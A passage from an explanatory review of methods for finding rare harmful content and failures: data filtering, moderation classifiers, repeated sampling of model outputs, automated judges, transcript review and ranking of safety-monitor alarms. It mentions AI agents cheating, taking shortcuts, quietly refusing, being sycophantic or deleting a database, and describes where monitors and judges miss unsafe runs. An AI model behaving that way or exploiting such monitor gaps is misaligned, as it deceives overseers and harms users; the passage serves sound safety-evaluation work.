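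The experts' examples were nearly all scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on them might have missed the same information in a lecture or an exam. To add variety, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added web pages that a language model had labeled.

Harmful information can also be a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. About 77% of the documents in its corpus contain at least one medical token (a word or part of a word), so removing every document with any medical content would discard most of the corpus. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but half the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical. Removing individual tokens instead of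 whole documents discards less harmless text for the same recall.

The harm done by a few missed documents is uncertain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly one for every 200,000 tokens in its original training, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, were largely resistant to training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, though that study measured answers to test questions rather than text prediction. Both studies added the new text in one block after the original training, and the same amount scattered through the original corpus might have less effect.

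Glarou and Jaggi also used the removed documents in a way that does not depend on finding them all. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting the most clearly medical ones. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

### How OpenAI collected examples for its moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted text. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team collected training examples in a loop.

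1. Draw a large random sample of text from OpenAI's live services, mask personal details and score every text with the latest classifier.
2. Choose some texts at random, some at random from those that score above a threshold in any category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the three selections and adjust the mix so that large groups of similar origin do not crowd out small ones.
4. Label the chosen texts, retrain the classifier and start again.

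The method is therefore meant to find positives and to locate the decision boundary. The random texts keep the training data close to what users write, and they can include harmful text that the classifier scores low. Drawing at random from the texts above the threshold, instead of taking the top-ranked ones, also makes a batch of near-duplicates less likely.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and the researchers labeled about 2,000 of them. They trained a second classifier on randomly chosen texts.

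| Category | Share of random texts | Share of selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

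About 40% of the selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the selected texts improved the classifier more in every category. The ratio for hateful threats is the least certain, because at a rate of 0.03%, the three random rounds together would have contained only about two threats.

Recall can still be low despite these gains. If 0.09% of the texts involve self-harm, each set of 500,000 contains about 450 such texts. Labeling 2,000 texts in a round would find about 37 of them, or 8%. That is a good number for training a classifier, but removing only those texts would leave about 92% of the self-harm texts in the set.

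Before the first round, Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3 write texts for categories that public data hardly covered, such as self-harm, from templates that varied details like the narrator and the type of text. For categories that were still short of examples after several rounds, they built prompts from harmful texts they already had and sent the generated texts to be labeled. Adding twice as many generated examples as real ones, without checking their labels, made the classifier worse. The researchers did not try selecting for diversity because it would have taken too much computing.

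### Labeling the cases a model finds confusing

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method Google's advertising reviewers use to search only along the boundary between harmful and benign ads. One example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of advertisements. A language model first labels a large number of ads from a short description of clickbait. A program then groups the ads in each class by similarity and looks for places where a "clickbait" group overlaps a "benign" one. It sends experts the most similar pairs with opposite labels from each overlap, giving priority to pairs that cover a larger part of the pool. Some of the experts' labels are used to train the next model, and the rest are used to test it.

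Krause and Chang compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
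| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot with 250 to 450 expert labels, while the smaller one barely improved. But the comparison changes both the choice of ads and the people who label them. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels may account for much of the gain. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen ads would have separated the two effects, though very few of those ads would have been clickbait, whereas about 40% of the ads in the selected sets were positives.

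If the first model labels a whole group of ads as benign, an unsafe ad in that group has no close neighbor with the opposite label, so the method never sends it to an expert. Testing on the selected ads cannot reveal these misses. Krause and Chang do not report recall, because experts disagree too often about which ads are unsafe for any label to serve as ground truth.

Google has also searched for positives directly. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* describes a system that groups similar ads and extends the verdict on one ad to others like it. The system cut language-model reviews by a factor of more than 1,000. Its recall was twice that of an older type of model, which could mean 20% instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%.

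### An agent with 300 documents to read

All these methods start from a description of what to find. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tested whether a language-model agent could discover what was wrong with a corpus without one. The corpus was 26.5 million web pages that an automatic pipeline had labeled as Slovak. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could count and group pages by their metadata without limit, but could read at most 300 pages. It was told to find systematic faults, without being given any types of defect to look for, and to report for each fault a rule that selects the affected pages and the number of pages affected.

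In the first run, the agent counted the pages on two free hosting domains, read samples of them and concluded that they were machine-made spam. It wrote a rule that selects all 1,408,437 pages on those domains. These pages had passed the pipeline's filters because each one was unique and the language detector classified it as Slovak. Three runs produced seven different rules. The agent stopped by itself each time, after reading between 173 and 197 pages.

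A native speaker then judged pages selected by each rule, mixed with random pages from the corpus and shown without their web addresses. The researchers left out pages the agent had already read. A page counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was junk, such as text that exists only to place links.

| What the rule selects | Share of corpus | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
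| Pages with three or more listed profanities | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| The same, outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Pages on sites with addresses starting "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Pages with six or more listed profanities | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Pages that three language detectors call Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| The same, without the free hosting domains | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
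| Random pages | | 2 of 25 |

Six of the rules did far better than the random control, but the "slo." rule did no better than the control. The agent had objected that the sites this rule matched copy the same machine-translated health articles from one another. Each article reads well, though, and the guidelines allowed decent translations. A judge who sees single pages without their addresses could hardly have noticed the copying, so the test may have rejected a real pattern that its definition of a defect did not cover.

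The agent also missed defects that simpler methods found. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model four fixed sets of 300 pages, one random and three chosen by a warning sign such as a low language score. These sets led it to a network of 1,717 adult spam pages and an advertising widget copied into unrelated sites. None of the three agent runs had reported either one. The best fixed set, the pages with the lowest language scores, led to four confirmed rules for $1.03, while each agent run led to two or three for $2.21 to $2.84. In a separate run, a stronger model proposed four more kinds of defect, the largest covering 903,273 pages, but nobody has checked them.

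The agent had an advantage in measurement because its rules came with exact counts and all seven together take 0.7 seconds to run on the whole corpus. Having a language model classify every page would cost at least $12,000.

### Why harmful text is a harder target

This kind of spam comes in bulk, and the smallest group the agent reported has 31,795 pages. The agent was told not to treat a single strange document as a finding. However, a single document with clear instructions for a weapon could matter a great deal. If one page in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 pages has about a 3% chance of including a harmful one.

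The agent's rules also depended on existing measurements. The adult spam rules use a count of listed profanities, and the Czech rules use three language detectors. A corpus rarely has a column for weapons knowledge, and producing one would require the kind of classifier that the search is meant to help build. The agent could also search the text itself, but only for one page in 13. If the corpus contained ten harmful pages of some kind, there would be a 45% chance that none of them were searchable.

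The procedure carries over best. An agent can propose a pattern, write a rule for it that takes little compute to run, and have a person judge the pages without knowing which ones the rule selected. For weapons text, that person would have to be an expert in the weapon.

Agents can be more thorough with the smaller data sets that developers use for fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that receives a summary of each part of the data set and can read individual examples. However, a summary may omit one harmful line among thousands.

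Some bad behavior may not come from rare items. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a search method that ranks fine-tuning examples by how closely they match an unwanted change in the model. In earlier work by others, removing the top 30,000 examples had eliminated 63% of one bad behavior. In the 2026 test, removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, apparently because much of the data slightly encouraged it.

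### Why nobody knows the recall

Researchers usually check the documents a filter has flagged. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched the weapons information they wanted to remove. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that of 975 documents a classifier had marked as severely harmful, only 2.7% were severely harmful and 61% were harmless. Both checks measure precision but not recall, because they leave out the harmful documents the filter missed. Šuppa and colleagues state that they do not know the recall of any of their rules, or what share of all defects the rules catch together.

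Tests on artificial documents are no substitute for tests on real ones. Chen and colleagues had no labeled examples, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless documents. The classifier with the highest F1 on these, 0.96, needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute and had scored 0.94. The combination removed weapons knowledge less well than the lower-scoring classifier alone, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

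Another way to judge a filter is to train a model on the filtered text and test what it knows. Chen and colleagues' chosen filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, so two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained. The model may have learned the answers from harmful documents that the filter missed or worked them out from ordinary science, and the test does not show which. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators also still produced unsafe pictures after training on a filtered pool. A majority vote classed only 1.0% of the 7.85 million admitted images as unsafe, too few to explain the result, so the generators were probably combining harmless elements.

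A random sample of the corpus could put a lower limit on recall, but certifying even 80% recall requires at least 14 positives in the sample. Finding that many would take about 82,000 labels for hateful threats, at the rate OpenAI saw in its prompts, and about 14 million for a kind of document that occurs once in a million. A language model could supply that many labels, but the limit would then not account for harmful text that the model fails to recognize.

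## Finding prompts on which a language model rarely fails

A filter can leave harmful knowledge in a language model, so developers also test the finished model. They send it a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and check whether it refuses. Here the pool is the set of prompts, and a positive is a prompt that can produce a harmful answer. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may get a hundred refusals and then one harmful answer. One safe answer therefore doesn't show that a prompt is negative, whereas one correct label is enough to classify a legal document.

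### When the label is random

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p each time and its answers are independent, the chance that it passes N trials in a row is (1 − p)^N.

| Failure rate per answer | Passes 5 trials | Passes 150 trials | Passes 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 98.5% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 95% | 22% | practically zero |
| 5% | 77% | 0.05% | practically zero |

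A single failure shows that a model can fail on a prompt, but it may still fail on a prompt it has passed many times. The number of positives found in the pool therefore depends on how often the searcher tries each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% had drawn at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

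Few developers can afford 10,000 answers to every prompt, so they have to choose which prompts deserve more trials.

### Ranking the prompts that passed

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, examined whether a few answers to every prompt can show which prompts to test further. They used AIRBench, a set of 5,694 prompts about risks named in regulations and policies, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B.

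1. Collect five answers to every prompt, and have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer is a failure.
2. Describe each prompt by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and 35 simple measures of its text, such as length and readability.
3. Train a classifier on the judged answers to predict how likely a prompt is to fail.
4. Set aside the prompts that have already failed, and rank the rest by predicted risk.
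5. Give the highest-ranked prompts many more trials.

To check the ranking, the researchers collected 150 new answers to every prompt. They call a prompt a hidden failure if it passed all five initial trials but failed at least one of the 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Harmful answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed in 5 trials | 771 | 84 |
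| Prompts that failed in 150 trials | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed the first 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |
| Lift (95% confidence interval) | 2.54 (2.30–2.81) | 1.87 (1.34–2.36) |

The share of harmful answers hardly changed between the two tests, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Collecting more answers makes the average more precise without systematically changing it, but each extra answer gives a prompt another chance to fail. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought five answers were enough. Seven Qwen prompts failed in the first test but, by chance, passed all 150 later trials.

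The top-ranked tenth of Qwen's prompts contained about a quarter of its hidden failures, and the other 589 ranked lower. Gemma's lift was lower, perhaps partly because the classifier had few known failures to learn from.

Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. One ranked each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and had a lift of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Another used the share of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbors that had failed, much like the model in Garnett and colleagues' search for conference papers, and had a lift of 2.31 for Qwen and 1.82 for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first helped with Gemma (1.64) but was worse than chance with Qwen (0.82). Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between methods could be due to chance.

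The test may understate how useful similarity is, because the researchers scored each prompt without using results from any prompt with the same intent. They did this to avoid rewarding near-copies, but a developer would also have five answers to each of those prompts and could use them.

The evidence is also thin in other ways. Larger models may fail less often, which would leave the classifier fewer examples. The researchers also tried a second set of 313 harmful requests, with Qwen and 25 answers per prompt. With a safety instruction in place, there were only two hidden failures by the main measure. One was in the top tenth of the ranking, but two failures are too few to tell a good ranking from a lucky one.

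### What a feedback loop would add

Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts once and gave every selected prompt the same number of trials. For Qwen, this meant 150 answers to each of 493 prompts, or 73,950 in total. The same total would be enough for 15 more answers to every prompt that had passed, with about 100 left over. The next table compares each plan's chance of catching a failing prompt, assuming the ranking puts 25.4% of failing prompts in the top tenth regardless of their failure rate.

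| Failure rate per answer | 150 answers, random tenth | 150 answers, top-ranked tenth | 15 answers, every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 20% | 14% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 24% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 54% |

Using the ranking works best for prompts on which the model fails 1% of the time or less, while spreading the answers evenly works best at 2% and above. Testing a random tenth of the prompts in depth, the baseline for the published lifts, works worst at every rate. A combined plan that samples a moderate number of answers per prompt from a larger share of the ranking might work better than all three.

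A full active search would choose the next prompt after every answer. It would drop a prompt as soon as it failed, since another failure there reveals nothing new, and it would gradually lower the priority of a prompt that kept passing. Suppose a top-ranked prompt has a 40.8% chance of being one that can fail, an average prompt has a 16.0% chance, and every prompt that can fail does so 2% of the time. After 64 passes in a row, the chance for the top-ranked prompt has dropped to 16%, so it is better to switch to an average prompt that has had no extra trials. The fixed plan would keep testing the top-ranked prompt until it had 150 answers.

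The search would also retrain its model on each new failure, as CAL does, so it could concentrate on subjects where it has already found failures and miss others. Suppose 50 prompts about fraud each fail 20% of the time, and 50 about poisons each fail 0.5% of the time. Five trials each would expose about 34 of the fraud prompts and probably one or none of the poison prompts (the chance of none is 29%). If none of the poison prompts failed, the search's model would rank the remaining 16 fraud prompts first and might leave the poison prompts near the bottom. Yet 150 trials each would expose about 26 of the poison prompts. A searcher can guard against this by reserving some trials for random prompts or for subjects with no failures so far.

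*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a feedback loop on AI agents that handle airline customers' requests. It replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios in the order set by a policy. The paper's own policy uses Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it randomly draws a failure rate that fits the results so far and multiplies it by a score for how serious a failure would be, then runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials fits a wide range of rates, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another trial.

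With 50 trials, the policy collected 86% of the highest possible total of failures weighted by seriousness, compared with 25% for running all scenarios equally often. A version that ignored the scenarios' descriptions collected almost as much, 82%. The descriptions helped only with budgets of up to 100 trials, when each scenario still had few results of its own.

However, failures were common in this test. Judging by the paper's figures, more than two in five trials failed when the scenarios were tested in turn. The total also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, so the policy can raise it by repeatedly testing one that always fails. Someone looking for new failures would need a different score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and should not be treated as safe.

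### Why found failures are not a failure rate

A search for failures picks prompts that are likely to fail, so its results exaggerate how often the model fails. Hidden failures made up 40.8% of the prompts in Qwen's top tenth, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed. Neither figure is the chance that an answer is harmful, and users may send quite different prompts.

Angell and colleagues show how to turn deliberately collected failures into a rate for one prompt. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and collect k answers from it. They then estimate the original model's failure rate as

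(1/k) Σᵢ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. This is called importance sampling. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original. The raw share is 50%, but the estimate is 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or 0.01%. Without the weights, the 500 failures would say almost nothing about the original model's rate.

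In the paper's tests, these estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

Even an accurate failure rate applies only to one wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase each request 25 times, with none of the rewordings designed to trick the target. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. A prompt can therefore pass every trial even though an obvious rewording of it often fails. Such large differences in risk between prompts with almost the same meaning also limit how well any ranking by similarity can work.

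Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that when a search finds no inputs that trigger a rare output, some methods report a probability of zero, although the true probability is not zero.

Some methods choose trials to measure a rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce uncertainty about a summary of the whole test, such as the number of prompts that succeed at least 95% of the time. This differs from a search for failures much as uncertainty sampling differs from active search. On two tests of AI agents, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than running every prompt equally often. It gave little advantage on a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always handled the same way.

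### How judging errors add up

Sampling 150 answers for each AIRBench prompt produces 854,100 answers, too many for people to read, so an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels them. One of the researchers labeled 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and their labels matched on 80%. The judge had labeled 90 of the 200 as failures, and the researcher agreed on 73 of those. The researcher also found 23 failures among the 110 answers that the judge had passed.

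The sample evidently contained a much higher share of flagged answers than the full experiment, where the judge flagged 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. The judge's recall of 76% on the sample is therefore probably too high for the full experiment. If the human had found failures among all of Qwen's unflagged answers at the same rate as in the sample, about 25% of Qwen's answers would be harmful, and the judge would have caught only a quarter of those. The unflagged answers in the sample may have been unusually hard to judge, in which case the true share of harmful answers is lower and the judge's recall is higher.

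False alarms matter more when a single flag is enough to count a prompt as failing. After 150 trials, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would mark as failing 14% of prompts whose answers are all safe. If errors were random, a false alarm on about one Gemma answer in 3,900 would be enough to produce all 214 hidden failures. If the judge makes more errors on certain kinds of prompt, the classifier may learn to pick out those prompts. A person can check this quickly by reading the flagged answers from the top tenth.

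The quality of a judge also depends on the instructions and the task. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses in a different safety test, and that most of its errors were failures to detect harm.

Judging errors distort measured rates as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of answers that a judge will flag as

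θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

where θ is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. With θ and f both at 0.1% and s at 90%, the judge flags 0.19% of answers, nearly double the true rate, and about half the flags are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from a set of answers with human labels and then solves the formula for θ.

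That correction fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluated customer-service style transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. In one part of the study, it flagged no defects. When that happens, only labels from people or some other independent check can reveal the true rate.

### Choosing which agent records to read

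An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and its transcript records its instructions, reasoning and actions, along with the results of those actions. Evaluators read these transcripts to find out whether an agent cheated, refused or did something dangerous on the way to an acceptable result, but they usually have far too many to read in full.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, collect advice from the British and American government AI institutes, the evaluator METR and others. They recommend reading some transcripts at random and choosing others for specific reasons:

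- successes with suspiciously few steps, which may show that the agent found a shortcut
- runs that hit an error or came close to a limit on length
- tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different scores
- cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one
- rare but important categories, such as mental health crises in a chatbot's conversations, at a higher rate than they occur

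Automated scanners can then cover the rest. In the paper's example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals, but other agents used different wording or quietly stopped working, so the researchers switched to a language model with a written definition of each type of refusal. They also advise evaluators to check a sample of the transcripts a scanner did not flag. For very rare behavior, they suggest starting with a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use when the target is cheating by internet search.

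How many false alarms to accept depends on the purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm, so the scanner should miss as few as possible, even if people have to dismiss some false alarms. An evaluator who wants to know how often a behavior occurs, or whether it causes failure, has to control both misses and false alarms.

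Reading the transcripts can also show that a failure comes from a faulty test. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. In an airline test with 50 tasks, they found faults in 25, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury drew their scenarios from the airline part of the same benchmark. A search policy that keeps returning to tasks that agents always fail may therefore spend much of its budget on faulty ones.

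### Ranking safety alarms for human review

Some developers run a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's actions look unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false in four combinations of monitor and test data. Its method ranks alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first. The positives in this search are safe runs that the monitor flagged by mistake.

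The method starts with a set of unlabeled alarms and, for each combination, 40 runs that people have confirmed as safe. These safe runs are a biased sample, because the monitor accepted all of them, while the search is for safe runs that it rejected. A classifier trained to separate the 40 runs from the alarms would copy the monitor's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues reduce the bias by shifting the descriptions of the confirmed safe runs toward those of the alarms, and by weakening the training signal that treats every alarm as unsafe. They train several models this way, then train a final model to reproduce the order on which those models tend to agree. Finally, they adjust the order using similarities between tasks and between alarms. No step uses labels for the alarms.

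The test covered 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find. For methods that involve random training, the counts are averages over three runs. PULDA is the strongest earlier method for learning from positive and unlabeled examples.

| Ranking | First 27 alarms | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, expected | 12.7 | 24.4 | 48.7 |
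| Monitor's own score | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a second judge | 18 | 28 | 50 |
| PULDA | 17 | 31 | 53.3 |
| New method | 22.7 | 37 | 65 |

The monitor's own scores ranked its alarms no better than chance, so raising its threshold would have discarded genuine alarms about as often as false ones. With the new method, 84% of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 63% of the first 104. The second judge was a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

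On a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms among the 5% it ranked most likely to be false, 42% more than the 66 PULDA found. But that 5% contains about 203 alarms, so more than half were genuine, and a developer who dismissed them all automatically would have ignored over 100 unsafe runs. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review and leave every alarm in force until a person has checked it.

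A team that mainly wants to catch dangerous behavior could read the list from the other end, though the test did not measure how well that works. The list leaves out unsafe runs that raised no alarm, so reviewers also need to read a sample of the runs that raised no alarm. The ranking also stays fixed while people read. Retraining after every batch, as lawyers do with CAL, could directly correct the bias of the 40 safe runs, because each verdict on an alarm is the kind of label the method lacks at the start.
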